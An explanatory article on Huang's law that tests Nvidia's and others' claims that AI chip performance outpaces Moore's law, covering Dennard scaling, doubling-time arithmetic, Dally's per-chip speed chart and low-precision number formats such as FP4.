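# Huang's Law and Industry Claims That AI Progress Outpaces Moore's Law

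## Moore's law and how rates of progress are compared

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little added cost. Transistors are the tiny electrical switches a chip uses to do arithmetic, and a modern chip has billions of them. For half a century, Moore's law has been the usual benchmark for progress in computing. Since 2018, Nvidia, the leading designer of chips for artificial intelligence, has said that its products improve much faster than this. OpenAI and others have made similar claims about AI systems and the price of using them. The best-known claim is Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Huang's law, the AI performance of the type of chip Nvidia makes grows much faster than the Moore's law rate, and in the strongest version of the claim, it more than doubles each year.

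A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video-game images. Training is the long computation that uses example data to set an AI model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Inference is running the trained model to answer a request. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how many additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part a chip can do each second. A token, roughly a short word or part of one, is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes and that providers bill for.

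### What Moore observed

Gordon Moore was head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), a short article for the magazine *Electronics*. He argued that, at any given time, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost per component. Adding components to a simple chip lowers the cost of each one, because the same piece of silicon in the same package holds more of them. But a more complex circuit is more likely to contain a flaw, so past some point a smaller share of the finished chips works and the cost per component rises again.

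Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled each year, and he projected that it would reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. He based this on a line through only five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* (1997), he told an interviewer that precision had not mattered to his argument, which was that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap.

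Moore's forecast held up, and in a 1975 conference speech, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, he explained why. He estimated that the number of components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, or sixteen doublings in sixteen years. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, which together make 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", much of which involved reducing wasted space between components.

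Little wasted space remained on the chips, so Moore expected cleverness to contribute at most another factor of four, and forecast that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. A factor of 640 is 9.3 doublings, which over sixteen years is one every 1.7 years. In a retrospective, *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he recalled rounding the share of cleverness up to half of the total, which gives exactly two years. He also recalled getting the timing wrong because he had expected a new kind of memory chip to sustain the yearly doubling until about 1980. Radiation from the packaging corrupted the chip's data, the product failed, and the slower pace began immediately.

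Moore's 1975 method applies directly to AI chips. A large total gain is the product of smaller gains, and the future pace depends on which of those can be repeated.

### Where "18 months" comes from

Much of the press gives the doubling time as 18 months, but Moore told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months." In an interview quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he traced the figure to Dave House, a colleague at Intel, the chipmaker Moore co-founded after Fairchild. According to Moore, House predicted that computer performance would double every 18 months because the number of transistors was doubling every two years and the transistors were also getting faster.

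There are other explanations for the 18-month figure. Tom Halfhill wrote in Microprocessor Report (2004) that people who wanted the law to fit the data took the midpoint between Moore's 12 months and his 24. Moore told an interviewer, in Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, that transistor counts had in fact doubled every 18 months "for a while". These accounts are compatible, but House's has the advantage of explaining why the figure is so often applied to performance, as when eWeek described Moore's law as a doubling of "computer processing power" every 18 months.

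The choice of which version of Moore's law to use makes a modest difference over a few years but an enormous one over decades. Halfhill started from 50 transistors in 1965 and calculated how many an economical chip should hold in 2004. Doubling every 12 months gives 27.4 trillion, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 24 months 37 million. Intel's Pentium M of that year had 170 million, which is a doubling every 21 or 22 months from the same starting point, so the two-year version fits transistor counts much better than the others.

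Mollick (2006) argued that Moore's law has seemed accurate for so long partly because people kept changing what it measured, from the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component, to the density of memory chips, and eventually to the speed of processors.

### Dennard scaling, and how speed parted from transistor counts

For thirty years, treating Moore's law as a law about speed rather than transistor counts did little harm, because the two rose together. They did so because of Dennard scaling, a rule Robert Dennard of IBM formulated in 1974, under which the power transistors use per unit of chip area stays constant as they shrink.

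Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor *k*, and lower its voltage by the same factor. Each transistor now takes up 1/*k*² of the area, so *k*² times as many fit on the chip. Each can also switch *k* times as often. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

where capacitance is the amount of charge that the transistor must move for each volt. Capacitance falls to 1/*k*, voltage squared falls to 1/*k*², and frequency rises by *k*. Multiplied together, these give 1/*k*². So each transistor uses 1/*k*² of the power, *k*² times as many share the same area, and the heat per unit of area does not change.

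From one generation of chips to the next, *k* was typically about 1.4, which meant twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, for the same power. The new chip could do up to 2.8 times as much work. At two years per generation, that is a doubling every 16 months, close to House's figure. Moore had already noted in his 1965 article that smaller structures can run faster "for the same power per unit area".

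Dennard scaling broke down around 2005 because voltage could not keep falling. At very low voltages, a transistor no longer switches off completely, so current leaks through it even when it is idle. Current also leaks through thin insulation. In his 2006 retrospective, Moore showed an insulating layer from Intel's newest manufacturing process that was only a couple of molecules thick, thin enough for electrons to tunnel through. When the voltage stays constant, power per transistor is (1/*k*) × 1 × *k*, which is 1, so a chip with twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast, gives off twice the heat. Even at the same frequency, the heat per unit of area rises 1.4-fold with every generation.

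Intel ran into this limit in 2004, when it dropped its plan for a 4-gigahertz Pentium processor. According to eWeek, Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, said that running transistors ever faster "just eats up more power" and that the company could instead use them for more on-chip memory or another core, a second processor on the same chip. Some commentators took the retreat as a sign that Moore's law was dying. Microprocessor Report pointed out that the law concerns the number of components that fit on a chip, which was still rising.

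Transistor counts kept rising, but the speed at which a processor runs a single sequence of instructions has lagged behind the trend for more than a decade, as The Chip Letter notes. To get more speed from more transistors, a programmer now has to split the work into pieces that run at the same time. This is hard to do with much ordinary software but very easy with the arithmetic of AI models, which is a large part of why GPUs suit it. Nvidia, however, attributes only a small part of the gains it reports to better transistors.

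Even while Dennard scaling lasted, processor speed could rise without an increase in transistor count. Mollick gives the example of Intel's 486 processor, which ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989, 27 million in a 1990 version and 41 million in a 1991 version, all with the same number of transistors.

### Turning a multiple into a rate

Companies usually announce progress as a multiple: so many times faster than the chip of so many years ago. To compare two such statements one has to convert them to a common rate. If a quantity grows by a multiple *M* over *T* years, and grows steadily, then

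annual factor = *M*^(1/*T*)

doubling time = *T* × ln 2 / ln *M*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The second formula only counts doublings: ln *M* / ln 2 is the number of doublings contained in *M*, and dividing the years by that number gives the time for each.

A thousandfold gain in ten years, the kind of figure Nvidia has used, works out to an annual factor of 1,000^(1/10), or 1.995, and a doubling time of 10 × 0.693 / 6.908, or 1.003 years. This is about one doubling a year, the pace Moore originally forecast in 1965. Doubling every two years gives five doublings in a decade, a 32-fold gain, while doubling every 18 months gives about a 100-fold gain.

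| Doubling time | Annual factor | Gain in 5 years | Gain in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.00 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 18 months | 1.59 | 10 | 102 |
| 2 years | 1.41 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 2.5 years | 1.32 | 4 | 16 |

The size of any lead over Moore's law depends on which version of the law the speaker uses. When Huang announced a "new law" in 2018, in a speech that The Chip Letter quotes, he gave the rate of Moore's law as tenfold in five years, which corresponds to doubling every 18 months. Doubling every two years would have given less than sixfold over the same period and made Nvidia's lead look bigger.

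The bottom row of the table matters because transistor counts may no longer double every two years. Fortune (2015) reported that Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, put the pace closer to two and a half years, and Fortune (2024) judged that the law, strictly speaking, no longer holds. In September 2022 Huang declared Moore's law dead, but Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, called it "alive and well" the same month. A claim to have beaten Moore's law is easier to support when measured against the slower pace that chipmakers may now be achieving than against the historical two years.

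Doubling times are clearer than yearly percentages, which are ambiguous unless the source says how they compound. Mollick reports that the density of memory chips improved by 31 percent a year, "or a doubling around every 26 months". At 31 percent compounded once a year, density would take about 31 months to double. The two figures roughly agree only if the rate compounds continuously.

A more serious weakness is that the formulas use only the two end points and assume steady growth between them. Suppose a chip's speed doubles over two years because it has more transistors, and engineers double it again in the same period with a trick that works only once. Speed has then quadrupled in two years, which is equivalent to doubling every year. If nobody finds another trick, speed will only double over the next two years. Over ten years, the same trick would raise a 32-fold gain to 64-fold and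 shorten the doubling time from 24 months to 20. One-off gains therefore raise the calculated rate most over short periods, such as the time between a product and its immediate predecessor.

### A count, a speed and a price

Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, with a condition on their cost. Carver Mead, the engineer who named the law, said in a conversation with Moore transcribed by Microprocessor Report (2005) that it has more to do with producing devices than with the computers they go into. Huang's law is about speed, usually measured in FLOP/s or some measure of AI work done per second. Other claims are about price, such as the dollars a provider charges per million tokens. All of these can be converted to doubling times (halving times for prices), which makes them look comparable, but the trends may have very different causes.

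Counts and costs can change at different rates even within one technology. In his 1965 article, Moore expected the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component to grow from 50 to 1,000 by 1970, equivalent to doubling every 14 months. He expected the manufacturing cost of each component to fall to a tenth over the same period, equivalent to halving every 18 months.

A chip's speed depends on how many transistors it has, how fast they switch, how designers arrange them and what kind of arithmetic they do. Speed can therefore grow faster than the transistor count for years, as it did with the 486, without any change in the pace of chip manufacturing. Users benefit from the extra speed, but it is little evidence of whether the gains will continue, which is what people generally want to know when they hear the word "law".

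Prices are an even less direct measure of progress in chips, since they also reflect competition, profit margins and the state of the market. In his 1997 interview with Scientific American, Moore said the price of computer memory had fallen 80 percent in a year. By the formula above, that is a halving about every five months, more than twice as fast as the yearly doubling of 1965. The fall came from a drop in demand rather than a fivefold gain in productivity. Memory makers had built expensive factories and were selling chips for whatever they could get while they waited for demand to recover.

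## What Nvidia and others have claimed since 2018

Huang announced his "new law" in March 2018 at GTC, Nvidia's conference for software developers. His evidence came from molecular dynamics, the simulation of how atoms and molecules move. He said that Nvidia's GPUs ran these simulations 25 times as fast as they had five years earlier, whereas Moore's law would have delivered a tenfold gain. Those gains work out to factors of 1.90 and 1.58 a year. The comparison did not involve AI, and it measured the speed of a whole program, so it included gains from better software as well as better chips.

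Huang's AI example in 2018 was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that helped start the current AI boom. Training it originally took six days on two Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's new DGX-2 server could train it in 18 minutes, roughly a 500-fold speedup. But the DGX-2 has 16 GPUs, eight times as many, so the speedup per GPU was about 60-fold.

### How the law got its name and its two definitions

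Tekla Perry named the law after Huang in *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* (2018), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Perry reported that Huang called it a "supercharged law" and wanted to count advances in architecture, interconnects, memory and algorithms as well as in circuits. Moore had counted only components, but any of the advances on Huang's list can make a program faster without adding a transistor.

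Christopher Mims, a technology columnist at the Wall Street Journal, brought the name to a wider public in September 2020 with a column that Slashdot excerpted in *Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law*. Mims wrote "I call it Huang's Law". The newspaper's podcast *Why Huang's Law Is the New Moore's Law* presented the name as his, but Nvidia credits IEEE Spectrum with it.

Mims defined the law as the observation that AI chips "more than double in performance every two years". Any growth above a factor of 1.41 a year meets this definition, so chips could obey Huang's law while barely outpacing Moore's. The growth reported in the column was much faster. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told Mims that the performance of the company's chips rose 317-fold between November 2012 and May 2020 "for an important class of AI calculations". Over seven and a half years, that is a factor of 2.16 a year,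 or a doubling in just under eleven months.

Nvidia adopted the stronger version. In *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*, a post on the company's blog, Merritt defines Huang's law as the prediction that GPUs will double AI performance every year. In the keynote it describes, Dally called the law "the metric that matters" and said he expected it to continue for the foreseeable future. People arguing about whether Huang's law is true therefore sometimes have different rates in mind, a factor of 1.41 or 2 a year.

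### Dally's chart, from the K20X to the B200

Mims did not specify the "important class of AI calculations", but it can be worked out from Dally's later slides. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a keynote at the chip designers' conference Hot Chips in August 2023, included a chart of the inference performance of single Nvidia chips, headed "1000X in 10 years". An older version at the end of the slides is headed "317X in 8 years" and stops at the A100, which Nvidia launched in May 2020. The chart's values are 3.94 for the first chip, the K20X of 2012, and 1,248 for the A100, a ratio of 317.

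Dally added another chip, the B200, at a workshop on the electricity use of data centers in November 2024. The table below combines the two versions, with values in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. The number in a format's name is its length in bits, so FP32 stores each number in 32 bits and INT8 stores whole numbers in 8. Tensor Cores are Nvidia's circuits for multiplying small matrices in one instruction. Structured sparsity is a hardware feature that skips work when at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero.

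| Chip | TOPS on the chart | What the value refers to | Gain over the chip before |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 3.94 | FP32 | |
| M40 | 6.84 | FP32 | 1.7 |
| P100 | 21.2 | FP16 | 3.1 |
| V100 | 125 | FP16 on Tensor Cores | 5.9 |
| Q8000 | 261 | INT8 on Tensor Cores | 2.1 |
| A100 | 1,248 | INT8 with sparsity | 4.8 |
| H100 | 4,000 | FP8 with sparsity | 3.2 |
| B200 | 20,000 | FP4 with sparsity | 5.0 |

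The chart's vertical axis is labeled "Int 8 TOPS", which fits only some of the points. The K20X performed 3.94 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, and the B200 reaches 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. The H100 has the same peak speed in FP8 and INT8, so its point would not move if Dally had used integers throughout.

There is a reasonable case for mixing formats, because each point is the highest inference speed the chip offered at the time, and customers whose models worked just as well with shorter numbers could benefit from it. But the chart does not apply to anyone who still needs 32-bit arithmetic. All its values are also peak speeds from data sheets, and real programs run slower.

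The mixing has a large effect on two of the steps. Halving the number of bits accounts for almost all of the rise from 125 for the V100 to 261 for the Q8000. The A100's 1,248 assumes that the model's weights have the pattern of zeros that the sparsity feature requires. Without that pattern, the A100 reaches 624, which reduces Mims's gain from 317-fold to 158-fold and the annual factor from 2.16 to 1.96, slightly less than a doubling each year.

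### The factors behind 1,000 and 5,000

In the same talk Dally split the thousandfold gain into four parts, much as Moore had done with chip density in 1975:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

The largest factor comes from using numbers with fewer bits, which need smaller circuits and less energy. StatNano (2023) reported that Dally said in the talk that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 would then cut the energy by a factor of 4 × 4, which matches his figure of 16. The second factor comes from instructions that each trigger many multiplications, which spreads the fixed overhead of fetching and decoding an instruction over more arithmetic. The third comes from Nvidia's move from a 28-nanometer manufacturing process to a 5-nanometer one.

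A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributes 4 of them to number formats, 3.6 to complex instructions, 1.3 to the manufacturing process and 1 to sparsity. The manufacturing process, which most people associate with faster chips, thus accounts for only about an eighth of the doublings. Moore's law at its usual pace would have produced five doublings over the same ten years. Dally's figures are rounded, and the boundaries between the categories are partly arbitrary, because circuits for complex instructions also use transistors that a newer process provides.

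Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's account of the talk, notes that links between GPUs multiply the single-chip gain further. Merritt's *Wide Horizons*, which Nvidia published on the day of the talk, puts the advances from scaling up to whole data centers at "million-x". Dally's chart leaves out these gains, which makes it one of Nvidia's more careful claims.

For the B200, the slides of Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, raised the total to "5000x in 12 years" and changed three items on the list. The factor for number formats doubled to 32 because of the new 4-bit format, the factor for the manufacturing process rose from 2.5 to 3, and a new factor of 2 appeared for die size, the area of silicon in the chip. The product of the new list is

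32 × 12.5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 4,800,

and the chart itself gives 20,000 / 3.94, or about 5,100.

The fivefold step from the H100 to the B200 is the largest in the chart since the V100's. It also relies the most on using more silicon and shorter numbers. The B200 joins two dies, each as large as the manufacturing equipment can make, into one GPU. Dally's slides list its speed as 20,000 TOPS in FP4 but 10,000 in FP8. In 8-bit arithmetic, it is therefore 2.5 times as fast as the H100 rather than five, and each die is only 1.25 times as fast.

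The title of the 2024 chart also includes "Efficiency 1250x in 12 years", where efficiency means operations per unit of energy. If speed rose 5,000-fold and efficiency 1,250-fold, the power a chip draws must have roughly quadrupled. The efficiency figure equals a factor of 1.81 a year, or a doubling every 14 months. That is much faster than Moore's law but slower than the annual doubling in Nvidia's definition of Huang's law.

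### From chips to systems and tokens

Huang's own figures have often been larger and less specific. In a conversation with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, he described the pace of AI as "easily Moore's law squared", according to The Decoder. He said Moore's law would bring about a hundredfold gain in a decade, while AI was probably advancing "at somewhere near 100,000x". A hundred squared is 10,000, a tenth of his estimate. He attributed the pace to GPUs replacing ordinary processors, machine learning replacing hand-written software, and AI helping to design new computers. The figure can't be checked because he didn't name a starting product, end product or task.

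In January 2025, the morning after his keynote at the CES trade show, Huang told TechCrunch that "our systems are progressing way faster than Moore's Law". Slashdot's *Nvidia's Huang Says His AI Chips Are Improving Faster Than Moore's Law* reports that he said the company's chips had improved a thousandfold in the past decade. He explained that Nvidia designs the architecture, chip, system, software libraries and algorithms together and can improve them all at once. OODA Loop's *Nvidia CEO says his AI chips are improving faster than Moore's Law* reports that Nvidia said its latest data-center product ran inference more than 30 times as fast as the previous generation. Dally's chart shows a fivefold gain in peak speed between the same two generations, so most of the 30-fold gain must come from something other than the arithmetic speed of a single chip.

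Much of the change since 2025 is in the unit of measurement. At GTC in March 2026, according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of the keynote, Huang said Moore's law "has run out of steam" and talked mainly about tokens. He claimed that a rack of Blackwell chips produces 35 times as many tokens per watt as the earlier Hopper generation, and cited an outside analyst who had put the figure at 50. He also claimed that a one-gigawatt data center would go from 2 million tokens per second to 700 million in two years, a 350-fold increase. A video in the keynote credited Nvidia with 40 million times more compute in ten years, a figure that includes a large increase in the number of chips.

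Huang went further in Berlin on October 21, 2026, when he said that Moore's law has basically come to an end, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. He said engineers therefore have to design everything together, including the chip, system, software, algorithms and the whole AI infrastructure. He also presented a ready-made data-center module that would cut construction time from months to days, according to *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector and offers tools to* (McHugh, 2026). Faster construction is useful to customers, but it would not show up in transistor counts or operations per second.

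Claims from outside Nvidia tend to be about price. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and compared this with a doubling every 18 months under Moore's law.

The next table compares the claims. Where a speaker gave a gain per chip generation, the annual factor assumes that a generation lasts two years. MLPerf, which appears in one row, is a set of standard AI tasks that companies use to time their hardware. In his Hot Chips talk, Dally showed that the H100 trained models up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had in its first MLPerf submission, and that better software alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast.

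| Date of claim | Quantity | From and to | Multiple | Years | Annual factor | Moore's law baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Molecular dynamics speed | GPUs of 2013 to GPUs of 2018 | 25 | 5 | 1.90 | 10x in 5 years |
| 2018 | AlexNet training speed | 2 GTX 580s to a DGX-2 with 16 GPUs | 500 | about 6 | 2.8 | none |
| 2020 | Peak inference speed, one chip | K20X to A100 | 317 | 7.5 | 2.16 | 2x in about 18 months |
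| 2023 | Peak inference speed, one chip | K20X to H100 | 1,000 | 10 | 2.00 | 2x in 2 years |
| 2023 | MLPerf training speed, best case | A100 to H100 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 2.14 | none |
| 2024 | Peak inference speed, one chip | K20X to B200 | 5,000 | 12 | 2.03 | none |
| 2024 | Operations per unit of energy | K20X to B200 | 1,250 | 12 | 1.81 | none |
| undated | AI progress in general | unspecified | 100,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 100x in 10 years |
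| January 2025 | Chip performance | unspecified | 1,000 | 10 | 2.00 | 2x in 1 or 2 years, depending on the report |
| January 2025 | Inference speed | Hopper to Blackwell | over 30 | about 2 | over 5.5 | as above |
| February 2025 | Price of a given level of AI | any model to a cheaper equal | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2x in 18 months |
| March 2026 | Tokens per watt | Hopper to Blackwell | 35 to 50 | about 2 | 5.9 to 7.1 | 1.5x per generation |
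| March 2026 | Tokens per second from 1 gigawatt | data center of two years earlier to Vera Rubin | 350 | 2 | 18.7 | "a couple of steps" |
| March 2026 | Total compute of a system | DGX-1 to Vera Rubin | 40 million | 10 | 5.8 | none |

The claims about a single chip's speed all imply that it roughly doubles each year. Factors of three or more appear only when the speaker counts several chips, measures the output of a whole system, uses price instead of speed, or doesn't define what is being measured. So the table contains little evidence that chips themselves are improving faster than they were in 2018, even though the headline multiples have grown enormously. Mollick observed that people similarly sustained Moore's law partly by changing what it measured.

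### The moving baseline

The version of Moore's law that speakers use for comparison has also changed. Tenfold in five years, a hundredfold in a decade and twofold in 18 months are nearly the same rate, that of the performance version of the law, which dates from the era of Dennard scaling. In the March 2026 keynote, Huang described Moore's law as performance "doubling every couple of years" and, two sentences later, as "twice the performance every year". When he compared Hopper with Blackwell, he said that Moore's law would probably have given "one and a half times more performance".

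At two years per generation, a 1.5-fold gain per generation means doubling every 3.4 years. That amounts to a 7.6-fold gain over a decade, about 130 times smaller than the thousandfold gain Huang claimed in January 2025. Slashdot reported that Nvidia's thousandfold gain in a decade outpaced Moore's Law, which it described as a yearly doubling of density. Against that baseline, however, Nvidia's gain falls slightly short, because ten yearly doublings produce a 1,024-fold increase.

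Some of this is loose speech and reporting, but the low figure is defensible. Huang was estimating what better transistors would contribute today, now that Dennard scaling has ended and manufacturing progress has slowed. The figure in Dally's list is even lower, a factor of 2.5 in ten years, or only 1.2 every two years. That kind of baseline estimates how much faster Nvidia's chips would be if its engineers had relied on manufacturing alone. But "faster than Moore's law" suggests to most listeners that computing is improving faster than it did in Moore's day, and the right comparison for that claim is the historical rate. Two years of progress at the 2018 baseline is a 2.5-fold gain, so a 35-fold improvement beats it by a factor of 14 rather than 23.

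### Was it too early to call it a law?

Within days of Mims's column, Joel Hruska rejected the idea in *There's No Such Thing as 'Huang's Law'* (2020), published on the technology site ExtremeTech. He complained that "an important class of AI calculations" is not a metric, and he argued that Nvidia's gains depended on Moore's law because most of the big jumps came with a new manufacturing process. His other two objections were about the future.

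Hruska argued that the record was too short. When Carver Mead popularized the term "Moore's law" in 1975, the trend had lasted about 16 years. Huang's law had lasted eight years if one started in 2012, and only three or four if one started with the first Nvidia chips he considered really useful for AI. He said that a "law" of smartphone performance proposed in 2010, when each new iPhone was nearly twice as fast as the last, would have looked silly by 2020. He suggested waiting until 2030 to judge Huang's law.

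The history of Moore's law only partly supports him. Moore based his 1965 forecast on even less data, and it held for a decade, but he then halved the predicted rate because one source of gains was running out. A real trend can slow down if much of its early speed came from gains that will not recur.

Hruska also objected that chipmakers had been "picking low-hanging fruit" by supporting FP16 and INT8, and that there are only so many useful shorter formats. Even Mims allowed that the law might not last, and quoted Steve Roddy, an executive at the chip designer Arm, who thought it could falter within a decade.

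In Dally's later data, the charted value rose from 1,248 for the A100 of May 2020 to 20,000 for the B200, which Nvidia announced in March 2024. That is a factor of 16 in about four years, so the annual doubling continued after Hruska declared it premature. However, a factor of 2 came from going from 8 bits to 4, and another factor of 2 from using two dies. Both chips' values assume sparsity, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The remaining factor of 4 means that the speed of one die in 8-bit arithmetic doubled about every two years, the same rate as transistor counts under Moore's law.

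This favors a weaker version of Huang's law, in which AI chips improve faster than Moore's law but the lead shrinks as the easy gains run out. The strong version had not failed by 2024, but it increasingly depended on steps that engineers can repeat only a few more times. Numerical precision can be halved at most twice more, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, and only if models still work. Doubling the silicon in each product raises its cost and power consumption.

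Dally is more optimistic. Merritt reports that he is confident the law will continue, but that each generation of chips will need new inventions in place of the physics engineers could once rely on. At Hot Chips he listed candidates including logarithmic number formats, sparsity in more parts of the calculation, and memory stacked in three dimensions. In a November 2024 talk, he said he expected about a tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and a further 10- to 100-fold gain from smaller and more specialized AI models, which would be progress in software. A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings, so at one doubling a year from the date of that talk, Nvidia would achieve all of the forecast hardware gain by early 2028.

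## Narrower number formats

Dally attributes a 16-fold gain to number formats, the largest factor in his account of the thousandfold gain. That figure became 32-fold when he added the B200. Shorter numbers are less precise, so the value of the extra speed depends on how much accuracy AI models and scientific programs lose by using them.

### How a chip stores a number

Floating point is the binary version of scientific notation. The number 6.5 is 110.1 in binary, or 1.101 × 2². A chip stores it in three parts: a sign, an exponent (here 2) and a fraction (here 101). The leading 1 is the same for nearly every number, so the chip leaves it out. The value is

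(−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^exponent.

More exponent bits give a format a wider range, and more fraction bits give it finer steps. In the table below, a label such as E4M3 means four exponent bits and three fraction bits (M stands for mantissa, another word for the fraction). The last column gives the largest rounding error relative to the number being rounded, excluding the smallest numbers in each format.

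| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Worst rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1 | 11 | 52 | about 10^308 | about 10^−16 |
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3 × 10^38 | 0.000006% |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.05% |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3 × 10^38 | 0.4% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 6% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 11% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 20% |

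### Why fewer bits give more speed

A chip multiplies two binary numbers much as people do long multiplication on paper. It multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the results, so doubling the number of digits in both numbers quadruples the work.

In his Hot Chips talk, Dally listed the areas of such circuits in an older, 45-nanometer manufacturing process. A multiplier for 32-bit whole numbers takes up 3,495 square micrometers and one for 8-bit whole numbers takes up 282, a 12-fold difference. To multiply floating-point numbers, the chip multiplies the fractions but only adds the exponents. Counting the leading 1, the fraction has 24 bits in FP32 and 11 in FP16, so by the square rule an FP32 multiplier should be 4.8 times as large as an FP16 one. Dally's areas, 7,700 and 1,640 square micrometers, give a ratio of 4.7.

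Shorter numbers also reduce memory traffic. The same slide lists 640 picojoules for reading 32 bits from external memory, more than 170 times as much as for multiplying two FP32 numbers. When a language model writes an answer for a single user, the chip must reread most of the weights it uses for every token, so shorter weights save time even if the multipliers are mostly idle.

Halving the number of bits usually doubles a whole chip's speed rather than quadrupling it, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). Wires and memories shrink only in proportion to the number of bits, and Tensor Cores still add up the products in 32-bit precision.

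Dally's two factors mix these rules. His factor of 16 for the step from 32 bits to 8 follows the square rule, and his factor of 2 for the step from 8 bits to 4 follows the proportional rule. Together they give 32, whereas the square rule for both steps would have given 64 and the proportional rule 8. The 32-fold factor is therefore a judgment about how to divide the credit, and another engineer could reasonably assign much of it to the circuits that use the shorter numbers.

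Data sheets alone cannot show how much speed comes from using fewer bits, because designers also choose how much silicon to give each format. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that INT8 ran on average 13 times as fast as FP32 on the same chip, and 30 times as fast on the H100, although it has only a quarter of the bits. Epoch AI attributes part of the difference to matrix instructions and other improvements that the FP32 circuits lack. Nvidia's specifications for Rubin, the GPU generation after Blackwell, list 17.5 quadrillion operations per second for FP8 and 4 quadrillion for FP16, a 4.4-fold difference for half the bits.

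### From 32 bits to 8

Nvidia added FP16 circuits to its data-center GPUs in 2016. Each training step involves calculating gradients, numbers that determine how much to adjust each weight. FP16 has such a narrow range that many gradients are too small for it and round to zero. Google's BF16 format avoids this by keeping all eight of FP32's exponent bits and using fewer fraction bits.

INT8 stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, with no exponent, and a shared scale factor converts them back to their original units. The steps between values are all the same size, so small numbers have large relative errors. Dally illustrated the problem with 4-bit formats for the numbers from 1 to 15, where the worst error was 33 percent with whole numbers and 13 percent with floating point. FP8, which arrived with the H100 in 2022, uses an exponent again.

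Eight bits cost very little accuracy in most models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open language models, compared FP8 versions with the BF16 originals. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 89.6 on seven benchmarks in FP8 and 89.5 in BF16. A model with 375 billion parameters stayed within 0.7 points on every benchmark, and one with 7 billion lost 1.2 points. (Parameters are mostly the model's weights.)

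### Four bits and a shared scale

Ignoring the sign, FP4 can represent only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To make them useful, software divides the numbers in an AI model into small blocks and stores a scale factor for each block. Converting numbers to a coarser format is called quantization.

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the two main 4-bit formats. MXFP4, an open standard, uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scale factors. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, stores each block's scale factor in FP8, and adds one FP32 factor for the whole table of numbers. Including the block scales, MXFP4 needs 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 needs 4.5. NVFP4 therefore uses 44 percent less memory than FP8.

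Suppose a block contains the six numbers in the table below and the rest are zero. Software chooses a scale factor that turns the largest number, 2.25, into 6, the largest FP4 value. This factor is 2.25 / 6 = 0.375, which FP8 can store exactly. The software divides each number by 0.375 and rounds to the nearest FP4 value. To read a number back, the chip multiplies the FP4 value by 0.375. MXFP4's scale factors must be powers of two, so here it uses the next one up, 0.5. The example leaves out NVFP4's third, table-wide factor.

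| Original | Divided by 0.375 | Nearest FP4 value | Result in NVFP4 | Result in MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 6.00 | 6 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| −1.20 | −3.20 | −3 | −1.125 | −1.00 |
| 0.90 | 2.40 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 0.5625 | 0.50 |
| −0.30 | −0.80 | −1 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| 0.08 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

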